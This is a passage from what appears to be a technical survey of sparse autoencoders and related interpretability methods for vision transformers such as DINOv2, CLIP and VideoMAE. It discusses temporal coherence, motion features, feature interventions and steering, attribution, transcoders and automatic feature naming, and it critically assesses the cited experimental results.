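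Smoothing the finished codes did not help. Dokme and Vishwanath tried replacing each code with a running average over time and, separately, choosing the top features from two neighbouring frames together. Their figures contradict their claim that these methods improve coherence. The best result was 0.280, and the other two were 0.210 and 0.150. The accuracy of an action classifier trained on the codes fell from 19.1 to about 7 or 8 per cent.

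### Training features to persist

The alternative is to reward persistence during training. Dokme and Vishwanath adapted a method from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies a contrastive loss to neighbouring words in a language model. In video, the loss compares the code of a patch at one time step with the code at the same position in the next:

L_temp = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ].

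Here s₊ is the cosine similarity of the two codes, and the sum covers that pair plus pairs of the first code with other patches in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss separates the matching pair from the others. With τ = 0.1, a matching pair with similarity 0.8 and a single other pair with similarity 0.5, the loss is about 0.05. If flickering lowers the matching pair's similarity to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69.

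The full objective adds λL_temp to the reconstruction error, so λ sets how much persistence matters. The comparison with other patches prevents the SAE from giving every patch the same code. But those patches can come from the same frame, so the loss also pushes apart the codes of two patches of the same tabletop. This might encourage features that distinguish places in the frame as well as features that identify objects.

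Two other versions change which patches form a pair:

- **Separate losses.** A second loss of the same form links horizontal neighbours within a frame.
- **Raster scan.** A single loss links consecutive patches when the clip is read row by row and then frame by frame.

Dokme and Vishwanath also combined the losses with a nested Matryoshka dictionary, in which the first 1,228 features, or 20 per cent, are meant to hold the broader concepts. The table shows results for DINOv2. Action accuracy is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the codes. Random guessing among 174 labels would score about 0.6 per cent.

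| Representation | Variance explained | Autocorrelation | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 activations | (original) | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard TopK SAE | 45.4% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Temporal loss | 32.0% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Separate losses | 31.8% | 0.290 | 20.2% |
| Raster scan | 41.8% | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Temporal loss, nested | 33.4% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 28.1% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

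Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that researchers can trade reconstruction for coherence by adjusting the strength of the contrastive loss. In the two nested rows, for example, the more coherent SAE has worse reconstruction.

The SAE trained on raster-scan pairs was slightly more coherent than the one trained on matching positions over time, and it reconstructed better. Yet a DINOv2 clip has 4,096 patches, so the raster scan creates 4,095 pairs, and only 15 of them cross from one frame to the next. Those 15 link the bottom right corner of a frame to the top left corner of the next one. Temporal pairing therefore can't be the only source of the improvement.

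Nesting had a larger effect, raising autocorrelation from 0.299 to 0.360. The nested SAEs also use BatchTopK, whose looser limit on each patch may itself reduce flickering. The table has no nested SAE without a contrastive loss, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from each change.

### Action accuracy and ablation

The best action classifier used separate losses with λ = 0.5 and reached 21.3 per cent, 3.9 points above DINOv2's own activations. The standard SAE gained 1.7 of those points. The test set was 2,000 of the 10,000 clips, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

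Higher accuracy also does not show that the atoms are meaningful. As a control, Dokme and Vishwanath froze the atoms at random directions and trained only the encoding layer. The classifier reached 19.6 per cent accuracy with these random atoms, compared with 19.7 per cent with learned ones. The learned atoms did improve reconstruction, explaining 91 per cent of the variance in vectors averaged over each clip, compared with 58 per cent for the random atoms.

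The code is also eight times as long as the activation, so a linear classifier has more inputs to use. This can make a large difference, as it did in a search experiment where Dokme and Vishwanath trained a linear map from video vectors to CLIP's text vectors and used action labels as queries. With DINOv2, the correct label template came first for 4.6 per cent of queries using the original activations, 13.0 per cent using the standard SAE's codes, and only 5.4 per cent using the SAE's reconstructions, which have the original 768 dimensions. The temporal loss added just 0.1 points to the standard SAE's result.

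To see which features the action classifier relied on, Dokme and Vishwanath zeroed the features with the largest weights without changing the classifier. They also zeroed the same number of randomly chosen features. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Features removed | Standard SAE, top | Standard SAE, random | Temporal SAE, top | Temporal SAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
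| 10 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 10.9 | 20.4 |
| 50 | 16.3 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

Removing the temporal SAE's ten highest-weighted features lowered performance by 9.3 points, while removing ten random features did not lower it. Dokme and Vishwanath interpret this as evidence that contrastive training concentrates information about actions in a few identifiable features.

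However, accuracy recovered to 16.1 per cent when they removed 90 more features. If the first ten had held information the classifier needed, removing more should not have raised accuracy. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute such reversals to interactions between positive and negative weights. The first ten removals may have left large weights on other features with nothing to balance them, which could account for much of the 9.3-point loss. For each design, Dokme and Vishwanath also chose the trained SAE that was most sensitive to ablation, which makes a large drop more likely. The ablation changes only the classifier's input, so it doesn't test whether DINOv2 itself uses these features.

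### Does the loss reveal smoothness or impose it?

The temporal loss relies on each position in the frame showing much the same thing from one moment to the next, and a moving camera breaks this assumption across the whole frame. On Kinetics-400, a classifier reached 33.3 per cent with DINOv2's original activations, 28.3 per cent with the standard SAE and 30.5 per cent with the temporal one, so the temporal loss made up only part of the drop. Dokme and Vishwanath think camera movement is the most likely reason for the remaining gap and suggest tracking patches with optical flow, which estimates how each part of the picture moves.

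Moving objects cause the same problem even when the camera is still. When a hand leaves a patch, a hand feature at that position should switch off, but the loss rewards an unchanged code. This matters most for the objects that define an action.

The most coherent nested SAE had a higher autocorrelation than DINOv2's neurons, 0.462 against 0.435. The loss may have added smoothness that the encoder lacks, or the SAE may have found directions in activation space that change more slowly than the average neuron. But it also explained far less variance than the standard SAE, so it may have discarded rapid changes that DINOv2 represents. Training the same SAE on clips with shuffled frames would help show how much smoothness the loss can create by itself.

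Research on language models gives reasons for caution about expecting features to be smooth. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions in a text, so a meaningful feature need not be smooth. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that deciding in advance which features should carry information over time biases what the SAE learns. It finds that features of ordinary SAEs already persist, at very different rates, so its method learns a separate rate for each feature. Dokme and Vishwanath's loss instead applies the same pressure to the whole code.

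The effect of contrastive training also depends on the encoder and layer. It hardly changed action accuracy for VideoMAE, which had already learned from video, but at layer 7 of DINOv2 it cut accuracy from 11.3 to 2.4 per cent. Dokme and Vishwanath tested only base-size encoders and kept the dictionary size and the limit of 64 fixed, so larger models or other settings may behave differently.

### Following regions through time

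An earlier paper, *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024), avoids fixed positions by grouping patches before looking for concepts. It divides each clip's activations into tubelets, which are connected regions that extend through space and time. It then averages the activations in each tubelet and uses convex NMF to group tubelets from different videos into concepts. A tubelet can move with an object, so its concept can too.

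Kowal and colleagues found concepts for position in the early layers of a model trained to track hidden objects, containers and collisions in the middle layers, and objects hidden from view in the late ones. They also compared models trained for different purposes, including VideoMAE, by measuring how much their concepts overlapped in the same videos. Many concepts recurred across models, and late layers tended to represent whole objects even in models trained without labels. The method averages over time before it finds concepts, so the flickering problem does not arise in the same form, but it can miss changes within a tubelet.

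Several related projects begin with a known action or event. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) compares pairs of videos and swaps activations between them to find where a video transformer represents the outcome of an action. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) builds an action classifier on predefined concepts and represents motion as sequences of human poses instead of words. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses key moments in a robot's movement to select SAE features for testing.

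Researchers can fit their own dictionaries with *Prisma* (2025), the open-source toolkit used for one of the CLIP dictionaries discussed earlier. It records activations from each layer of image and video transformers, including the supervised ViViT and the self-supervised V-JEPA. Besides SAEs, it supports transcoders, which use sparse features to approximate the computation between layers, and crosscoders, which are used to find features shared by several layers or models.

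### Which features encode motion?

A persistent feature may contain no information about movement. Even a feature that activates as a ball moves left may respond only to a ball on the left side of the picture. Li and colleagues designed a test to identify features that depend only on position.

They made 3,000 videos of a white ball moving on a grey background. The ball's starting point is random and can lie far outside the picture, which makes every visible position equally likely at every time step. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position therefore has the same expected activation, μ, throughout the clip. Let τ(t) now be a property of the motion at time t, such as speed, and τ̄ its average over the clip. The expected covariance between the feature and this property is

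(1/T) Σₜ μ(τ(t) − τ̄) = 0,

because deviations from an average add up to zero. If the average covariance over all videos is clearly different from zero, the feature can't depend on position alone.

Li and colleagues tested for speed, horizontal and vertical velocity, size of acceleration, and direction. They used L1 SAEs because Dokme and Vishwanath had found flickering with TopK. The table counts the neurons and features that passed the test for at least one property. Most SAE features never responded to the artificial ball, so the last column gives the number that could be tested.

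| Encoder | Neurons, of 768 | SAE features, of 6,144 | SAE features assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 540 | 172 | 571 |
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on action labels | 707 | 109 | 637 |
| TimeSformer, fine-tuned on action labels | 426 | 13 | 93 |
| DINOv2, frame by frame | 0 | 0 | 597 |

DINOv2's zeros are expected, since it never combines frames. VideoMAE evidently represents more than a ball's position, even before it learns any action labels. The test can't determine which property of motion a feature encodes, because a feature that responds to acceleration may also correlate with other properties.

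A feature that only tracks the frame number could also pass if some property of the motion tended to be larger early or late in the clips. DINOv2 has no information about frame numbers, so it does not control for this.

Li and colleagues then removed the directions spanned by the flagged atoms from the fine-tuned encoders' activations and measured action accuracy on Something-Something v2. This lowered VideoMAE's accuracy from 62.9 to 57.2 per cent. Removing the same number of random features, or of features with little relation to the ball's motion, lowered it to 60.2 per cent. For TimeSformer, removing the motion features lowered accuracy from 49.5 to 46.0 per cent, and removing features with little relation to motion lowered it to 45.5 per cent.

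They also tested 35 pairs of actions that differ in a single aspect of movement, such as pushing left and pushing right. VideoMAE chose correctly between the two in 95.4 per cent of cases. Removing the motion features lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and removing random features lowered it by 0.9.

The small effect may mean that the artificial ball did not reveal the motion features that matter for real actions. Li and colleagues favour another explanation, that the final classifier works out movement by combining features for an object's position at different times. Classifiers built on DINOv2, an image encoder with no motion features, perform respectably on the same action labels, which is direct evidence that this is possible.

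## Does the vision model use the features?

As VideoMAE's motion features suggested, a feature can carry information about an image that the rest of the network largely ignores.

A feature can be present in a network's activations without affecting its output. For example, if a feature tracks the brightness of a photograph and its atom is perpendicular to a classifier's weights for "duck", changing the feature's strength doesn't change the duck score. A feature can also correlate with the output without helping to produce it. A feature for reeds might be active in most photographs that a network labels "duck", because ducks live among reeds, even though the classifier relies on the bill. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers use an intervention, in which they change the feature inside the network, leave the rest of the activation alone and compare the outputs.

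### Changing one feature

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, write the edit as

x′ = x + (g − 1) z_k w_k,

where z_k is the feature's coefficient and w_k is its atom, the k-th column of W_dec. Setting g to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves the activation as it was, and 2 doubles the feature.

One could instead multiply z_k by g and decode the whole edited code. That gives x′ + (x̂ − x), which includes the SAE's reconstruction error, so the activation would change even with g = 1. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an SAE with an L1 penalty approximated the activation (2.6, 0.8) as 1.9 d₁ + 0.9 d₃, or (2.44, 0.72). Removing d₃ with the formula for x′ gives (2.06, 0.08), while decoding the edited code gives (1.9, 0). The two results differ only by the reconstruction error.

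The reconstruction error can be large. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of steering CLIP, replaced the encoder's final CLS vectors with an SAE's reconstructions, without editing any features. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 56.6 to 36.3 per cent.

If the SAE captures only part of a property, the formula leaves the rest in the error, and the network can still use it after the feature is removed. An edit with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

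### Editing birds and beaches

Stevens and colleagues built an interface for such experiments on frozen CLIP and DINOv2 encoders. A user marks some patches of a photograph, such as those covering a blue jay's wing. The interface adds up the SAE codes of those patches and displays example images for the strongest features. The user picks a feature and lowers its value. The program decodes the edited code, adds back the original reconstruction error (which amounts to the formula above) and passes the result to the part of the system that makes the prediction.

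For birds, that part was a linear classifier on CLIP's CLS token, which identified 200 species with 79.9 per cent accuracy. Stevens and colleagues give four examples of what happens when a feature is suppressed:

| Photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | yellow feathers | gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
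| Purple finch | red feathers | field sparrow |

Each new species resembles the old one without the marking. This fits Stevens and colleagues' names for the features better than an arbitrary change of label would.

For segmentation, a trained linear head assigned one of 151 labels to every DINOv2 patch. Suppressing a sand feature in all patches changed the label of a beach from "sand" to "earth, ground" and "water". Suppressing a bed feature changed the bedspread's label to "table" but left the pillows labelled "pillow". Suppressing a car feature removed every car and a van from the label map.

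The rest of each scene kept its labels. Stevens and colleagues take this as a sign that the features are functionally independent, but the formula explains much of the result. Where a feature is inactive, z_k is zero, so removing the feature doesn't change that patch. The change could spread to other patches only through the encoder's final layer, which mixes information between patches.

These are selected examples that people found by hand, without a count of failures. Stevens and colleagues also don't report how a simpler direction performs. They criticise TCAV, which fits a direction to labelled examples of a concept such as "striped", for finding only correlations, but one can subtract any direction from an activation, including one from TCAV or a linear probe (a linear classifier trained to detect a property). The SAE's advantage is that it provides candidate directions without labelled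 examples. It is still unclear whether its edits are also more precise.

### How many features can steer CLIP?

Joseph and colleagues systematically measured how features affect CLIP's output. They compared each image with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, turned the similarities into probabilities, and then set one feature to a high value in every patch. A feature's steerability is roughly the sum of the squared changes in probability over all words, averaged over images. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores close to 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

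In CLIP's deeper layers, typically 10 to 15 per cent of features scored above 0.1. At layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features did, and about 100 of them moved all the probability to a single word. Others affected a group of related words, such as an "apache" feature that raised the probability of "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". The score doesn't measure whether the words are related, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would also score highly.

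A similar share of CLIP's own neurons was steerable, but the dictionary has 49,152 features and the layer only 768 neurons. Using a quarter of each at layer 11 (about 12,000 features and fewer than 200 neurons), Joseph and colleagues could strongly promote about 550 words with features and 50 with neurons. They present this as a large advantage in control, but they promoted more words per neuron than per feature. Testing as many random directions as features would show how much of the advantage comes from what the SAE learned.

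The features that scored low may still matter. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may work only in combination with others, that the vocabulary may lack the right word, or that forcing a feature to a value as extreme as 150, as they did, may push CLIP into states it never normally reaches. This last problem could also affect the high scores. Forcing a feature to 150 shows what its direction can do to the output, but removing it from an image where it is naturally active is a better test of whether CLIP uses it.

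### Hair colour, backgrounds and written words

Joseph and colleagues removed features in three tasks where CLIP relies on the wrong evidence. One task is to classify gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where blond hair misleads the model. Another is to separate water birds from land birds in Waterbirds, a set of images with birds pasted onto new backgrounds, where the landscape misleads it.

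To choose features, they compared each feature's average activation on images with and without the misleading property. They zeroed every feature whose average was higher on images with the property by at least a threshold, which they tuned on separate images. As a control, they selected and zeroed neurons in the same way. The table shows percentage accuracy on the group of images that CLIP classifies least accurately.

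| Edit | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 22.4 |
| Neurons, best layer | 78.9 (layer 0) | 22.4 |
| SAE features, best layer | 81.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 24.6 (layer 2) |
| SAE features, other groups may lose up to 4% | 86.7 (layer 9) | 36.6 (layer 5) |

SAE features helped in every layer on CelebA, but on Waterbirds they did not improve the worst group in seven of twelve layers. Joseph and colleagues suspect that diffuse properties such as landscapes are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with others, and that localised ones such as hair are easier to separate in later layers.

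The gains on the stricter measure are small. All the CelebA figures for this group are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group has 180 images and that the improvement from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent is six images. On Waterbirds, even the best result is well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two classes. The figures also come from the best-performing SAE for each layer and task.

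The third task was defence against typographic attacks, in which a word written across a photograph misleads the classifier, so that CLIP may answer "tiger" when the photograph shows something else. To find the features responsible, Joseph and colleagues added words to ImageNet photographs and looked for features in the last layer that became more active. They then included features with similar atoms, which brought the total to 495, or about 1 per cent of the dictionary, and set them all to zero.

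The main comparison is with Defense-Prefix, which leaves the image encoder unchanged and inserts a learned token before each class name. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack on three benchmarks, the last by Materzyńska and others.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE features removed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
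| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance. Removing features beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point, but combining the two methods does at least as well as either alone in every test. Removing the features also lowers ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. These results are good evidence that CLIP uses the removed directions to read words in images. They don't show that the task needs an SAE, because the main results don't include a test of a single direction fitted to images with and without writing.

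### What changes when CLIP adapts to a task

A model that improves at a new task may have learned to detect new things or to use what it already detected. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* using PatchSAE, an L1 SAE with 49,152 atoms trained on all the tokens in a late layer of CLIP.

They first checked that the features matter for classification. For each ImageNet class, they ranked features by how many patches activate them in that class's training images, then kept or removed the top ones. CLIP's original accuracy was 68.25 per cent. It fell to 64.82 per cent with every feature kept, because of reconstruction error, and to 0.1 per cent, which is chance, with every feature removed. Removing a class's own top features lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random features,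 or of features common to the whole dataset, made little difference until the number became large. Choosing the features requires knowing the class, so the method tests their importance but can't classify new images.

Lim and colleagues then studied MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP by training a few extra tokens in the image and text encoders while the original weights stay fixed. MaPLe learned from a few examples of half the classes in each of eleven datasets. For five of these datasets, the table shows how many top features per trained class, on average, stayed prominent after adaptation, dropped out, or newly appeared. It also shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after adaptation.

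| Dataset | Kept | Lost | New | Accuracy, trained classes | Accuracy, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 11.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 53.5 → 56.2 | 66.5 → 60.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9 → 73.8 | 67.2 → 68.2 |
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3 → 88.1 | 69.3 → 68.4 |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1 → 75.2 | 53.4 → 55.6 |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6 → 73.1 | 62.4 → 55.8 |

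The clearest case is flowers, where MaPLe raised accuracy on the trained classes by almost 32 points, yet the top SAE features hardly changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that MaPLe mostly connects existing features to the right classes. Satellite images are the exception, with about four new top features per class. The gains in the table come from MaPLe, since the SAE is only used to analyze what changed.

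The method somewhat favours this conclusion. Lim and colleagues used an SAE trained on the original CLIP for both models, so anything MaPLe added outside that dictionary would end up in the reconstruction error. MaPLe also can't change the encoder's weights. Full fine-tuning can, so it may well create more new features, but Lim and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Steering without labels

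Joseph's and Lim's teams needed labelled images to choose features, but Chatzoudis and colleagues tried to improve CLIP's classification without any. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering, trains a TopK SAE on CLIP's final CLS vectors and amplifies every active feature of a test image by the same factor. It adds only the resulting change to the original vector, as in the formula for a single feature, and then restores the vector's original length.

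Accuracy improved on all nine datasets tested when the SAE was trained on unlabelled images from the same dataset. The largest gain was 4.12 points, on CIFAR-100 with 16-pixel patches. The next table compares methods on three datasets, using CLIP with 32-pixel patches. CUB-200 is the set of 200 bird species from the earlier experiment. The last method in the table searches for a better text prompt for each test image, which takes far more computation.

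| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 61.1 | 51.8 | 56.6 |
| SAE reconstruction | 58.2 | 48.1 | 36.3 |
| Reconstruction with features amplified | 62.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Visual Sparse Steering | 64.5 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Prompt tuning (C-TPT) | 64.9 | 52.5 | 63.2 |

Chatzoudis and colleagues say that steering matches or exceeds prompt tuning. This is roughly true on the first two datasets, but steering is five points behind on Tiny-ImageNet. Its main advantage is that it adds less than 0.1 per cent to CLIP's computation.

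A short calculation shows why amplifying every feature can help. The active features add up to x̂ − b, where the offset b is close to the average CLIP vector. If α is the strength of the steering, then before rescaling

x′ = x + α(x − b) + α(x̂ − x).

The second term pushes the image away from the average, which emphasises whatever is unusual about it. The third is reconstruction error, which would vanish with a perfect SAE. The method would then reduce to x + α(x − b), which requires an average but no dictionary. The main comparisons leave out this baseline, so the gains do not yet show that individual features matter.

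Reconstruction error also explains when steering fails. An SAE trained on three datasets together reconstructed the bird photographs worse than predicting the average would, and steering with it lowered accuracy by 2.95 points. On photographs of aircraft, which that SAE had never seen, accuracy fell from 24.9 to 18.6 per cent. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore skip steering when the error on an image is too large. With this safeguard, accuracy on aircraft returned to 24.9 per cent because the safeguard skipped steering on nearly every image.

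They also estimated how much choosing features more carefully could help. For each test image, they found 50 similar training images and amplified the features that were more typical of neighbours with the likely label than of the other neighbours. Given the neighbours' true labels, this raised accuracy by as much as 21.4 points. In the same case, using the difference between the two groups' average CLIP vectors, without an SAE, raised it by 20.2 points. Across three datasets and two versions of CLIP, the SAE did better in four of six comparisons but did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, by up to seven points. It also did better in four of six when CLIP guessed the neighbours' labels. Most of the gain evidently comes from the neighbours, and the SAE adds something on fine-grained images such as birds.

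### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

All these interventions concern what happens after a feature becomes active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) examines what in the image activates it. Because attention passes information between patches, the cause may lie outside the patches where the feature is strongest, as the "Elsewhere" features of DINOv2 already suggested.

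One of their CLIP features, which they call "Despair", is strongest on a patch of bare floor, but it fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face occur together elsewhere in the picture. Someone looking at the activation map alone would have no reason to connect the feature with either.

Han and colleagues used attribution to find the evidence. Attribution divides responsibility for a number among the inputs that produced it. Their preferred version, AttnLRP, starts with the feature's activation and works backwards through the SAE's encoding layer and the transformer. At each step it splits the value among the inputs to that step, until every image patch has a share. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

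Attribution methods are approximations, so Han and colleagues tested the maps by intervening on the image. They started with a blank picture, inserted patches in order of importance and recorded how quickly the feature's activation recovered. Patches chosen by attribution restored it faster than patches chosen by activation at every layer they tested, and AttnLRP did better than three other attribution methods. Attribution did modestly better even for features that are active on the same patches that cause them to activate. Mostly blank pictures are unusual inputs for CLIP, but the test used them for both rankings.

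To estimate how common the mismatch is, they inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9 it was rare and involved only features on the CLS token. It peaked at layer 22, where about 14 per cent of features fired away from their evidence, often for abstract ideas such as "three" or "knight in armour". The judgments are subjective, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and come from one encoder. Most features in layer 22 still fired where the evidence was, so activation maps are a reasonable first guess but need checking in late layers.

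### Replacing the computation between layers

SAEs leave out the computation between layers, which transcoders approximate. A transcoder receives the input of a transformer's feed-forward block, converts it to a sparse code and predicts the block's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer also help to predict the outputs of all later blocks:

ŷ_j = z₁W₁→ⱼ + z₂W₂→ⱼ + … + z_jW_j→ⱼ.

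Here ŷ_j is the predicted output of block j, z_i is the sparse code at layer i, and W_i→ⱼ maps that code to a contribution to block j. The prediction is a sum, so one can read off each layer's contribution.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues applied this to CLIP in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (April 2026). Their transcoders explained between 85 and 95 per cent of the variance in the blocks' outputs. They then removed the real blocks and ran CLIP on the transcoders' predictions, so errors in one layer carried over to the next. The table shows classification accuracy for the CLIP version with 32-pixel patches.

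| What the transcoder replaces | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7 | 80.4 |
| CLS token only, all twelve layers | 61.7 | 80.9 |
| All tokens, last five layers | 62.1 | 80.4 |
| All tokens, all twelve layers | 51.1 | 68.9 |
| The same, with ordinary transcoders | 53.9 | 70.1 |

Replacement works well for the late layers and for the CLS token, but complete replacement loses more than ten points. Ordinary transcoders, which use only the features of the block's own layer, do slightly better under complete replacement, so the cross-layer design is more useful for tracing contributions than for accuracy. The CLS result is weaker than it looks because the real blocks still process every patch, and attention passes their results to the CLS token. Replacing each block's output on that token with its average would show how much that output matters.

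The transcoder's scores for each layer's contribution suggest that a patch token's output at each layer depends mostly on features from that same layer, while the CLS token's output draws on features from many earlier layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested these scores by editing the transcoder's prediction for the final block. Removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.5 to 74.9 per cent, whereas keeping only the contributions of the four highest-scoring layers gave 80.6. The difference between the two edits was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where they gave 59.7 and 60.0 per cent, compared with 61.3 for the full transcoder.

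These tests remove the contributions of whole layers, so they do not show what any single feature does. The transcoders also leave attention unchanged, so they could not explain, for instance, how information about a few spilled pills reaches an image patch that shows only bare floor.

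## How are visual features named automatically?

The survey of residual stream features described earlier required people to annotate about 6,600 features by hand. DINOv2's dictionary alone has 32,000, so researchers usually leave the naming to a program. Most such programs work in three steps:

1. **Gather evidence.** The program finds the images and patches on which a feature is strongest. The vision encoder and the SAE can do this without any words.
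2. **Propose a description.** The words may come from human annotators, a word list, CLIP's text encoder, a captioning model or a language model.
3. **Score the description.** The program checks whether the description predicts where the feature is active. This usually takes another model that can interpret text.

Some methods use language in the first step too, such as the caption-based one of Chiaburu and colleagues.

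Most naming methods from before 2025 were designed for neurons. They also work for SAE features, because neurons and SAE features both produce a number for each image or position.

### Matching features to a fixed vocabulary

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used no language model at all. They merged several image collections in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, often pixel by pixel, and added eleven colour names by program. For each neuron in a convolutional network, they marked the positions with the highest 0.5 per cent of its activations. They then compared the marked region M with the region L that carries a given label:

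IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Bau and colleagues summed the intersections and the unions over the whole collection, then gave each neuron the best of 1,197 labels, as long as its IoU exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 per cent of their area.

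People accepted 71 per cent of these labels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of these labels and 82 per cent of the human ones. The figures cover only neurons that people had already found interpretable. The collection had too few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect. A limited vocabulary can also make a label too specific. For example, a neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk". Li's comparison of SAE features with COCO outlines has the same limitation.

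*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the human annotations with CLIP. The method uses CLIP to compute the similarity between every image in a collection and every word in a list, which gives each word a profile of scores across the images. A neuron's activations on the same images form another profile, and the method labels the neuron with the word whose profile matches best. This also works on encoders trained without captions, because the network under study does not need to share an embedding space with text.

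Comparing profiles by cosine worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. A better score for a word t is

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t),

where B is the set of top-activating images, p(t | B) is how probable CLIP finds the word for those images, and p(t) is how probable it finds the word in general. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.6 for the top images and 0.3 in general, while "zebra" has 0.4 and 0.01. With λ = 0, "animal" wins. With λ = 1, the scores are ln 2, or about 0.69, for "animal" and ln 40, or about 3.69, for "zebra". Oikarinen and Weng got their best results from a softer version, in which an image can belong to B to some degree.

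The labels were tested on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for a class and so has a known name. The table shows the average similarity between the proposed and true names, measured with a sentence encoder unrelated to CLIP.

| Method | Vocabulary | Similarity to true name |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | its own labels | 0.295 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection's labels | 0.420 |
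| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 0.416 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | the ImageNet class names | 0.975 |

The two methods used different images here, but CLIP-Dissect also did better on a scene classifier when both had the same images and vocabulary, correctly naming 58 per cent of the neurons compared with 44 per cent for Network Dissection.

The last row of the table shows that matching is nearly perfect when the correct label is on the list, but nobody knows whether it is for a hidden feature. Oikarinen and Weng judged the label chosen from the 20,000-word list a good match for 65.5 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

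### Words as directions in CLIP's space

For SAEs trained on CLIP's final image vectors, a program can name a feature without using images by choosing the word whose CLIP text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the feature's dictionary vector. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies this method to SAEs for three CLIP encoders. Its example names range from colours such as "maroon" to more complex ideas such as "conversation", and they fit the images from four datasets that most strongly activate the features.

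Those are selected examples, and the rule returns the nearest word even if no word fits. Few features in Zaigrajew and colleagues' CLIP dictionaries had a clear match. There is also a gap between image and caption vectors, so an atom learned from images may point somewhat away from every word.

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) goes further and uses the word vectors themselves as the dictionary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives its objective as

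minimise ‖a − Tc‖² + λ‖c‖₁,

where a is CLIP's vector for an image, the columns of T are the vectors of the words, and c contains the weights. This is the L1 problem from the section on basic SAEs, except that the atoms are fixed in advance and only the weights vary. The result might describe a photograph as so much "dog", so much "beach" and so much "sunset".

SpLiCE's features don't need naming afterwards, but it can express an image only with words from its list. If CLIP represents a texture that has no common name, SpLiCE has to approximate it with several loosely related words or leave it in the reconstruction error. A learned dictionary could give that texture its own atom, which a person might then recognise from the images. Both methods depend on a space shared with text, so neither applies directly to DINOv2.

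### Captioning the evidence

A single word is often not enough to describe a feature. MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes phrases instead. According to *DeViL* (2023), it learned from more than 50,000 descriptions of neurons, which people wrote based on each neuron's top 15 images with the inactive regions hidden.

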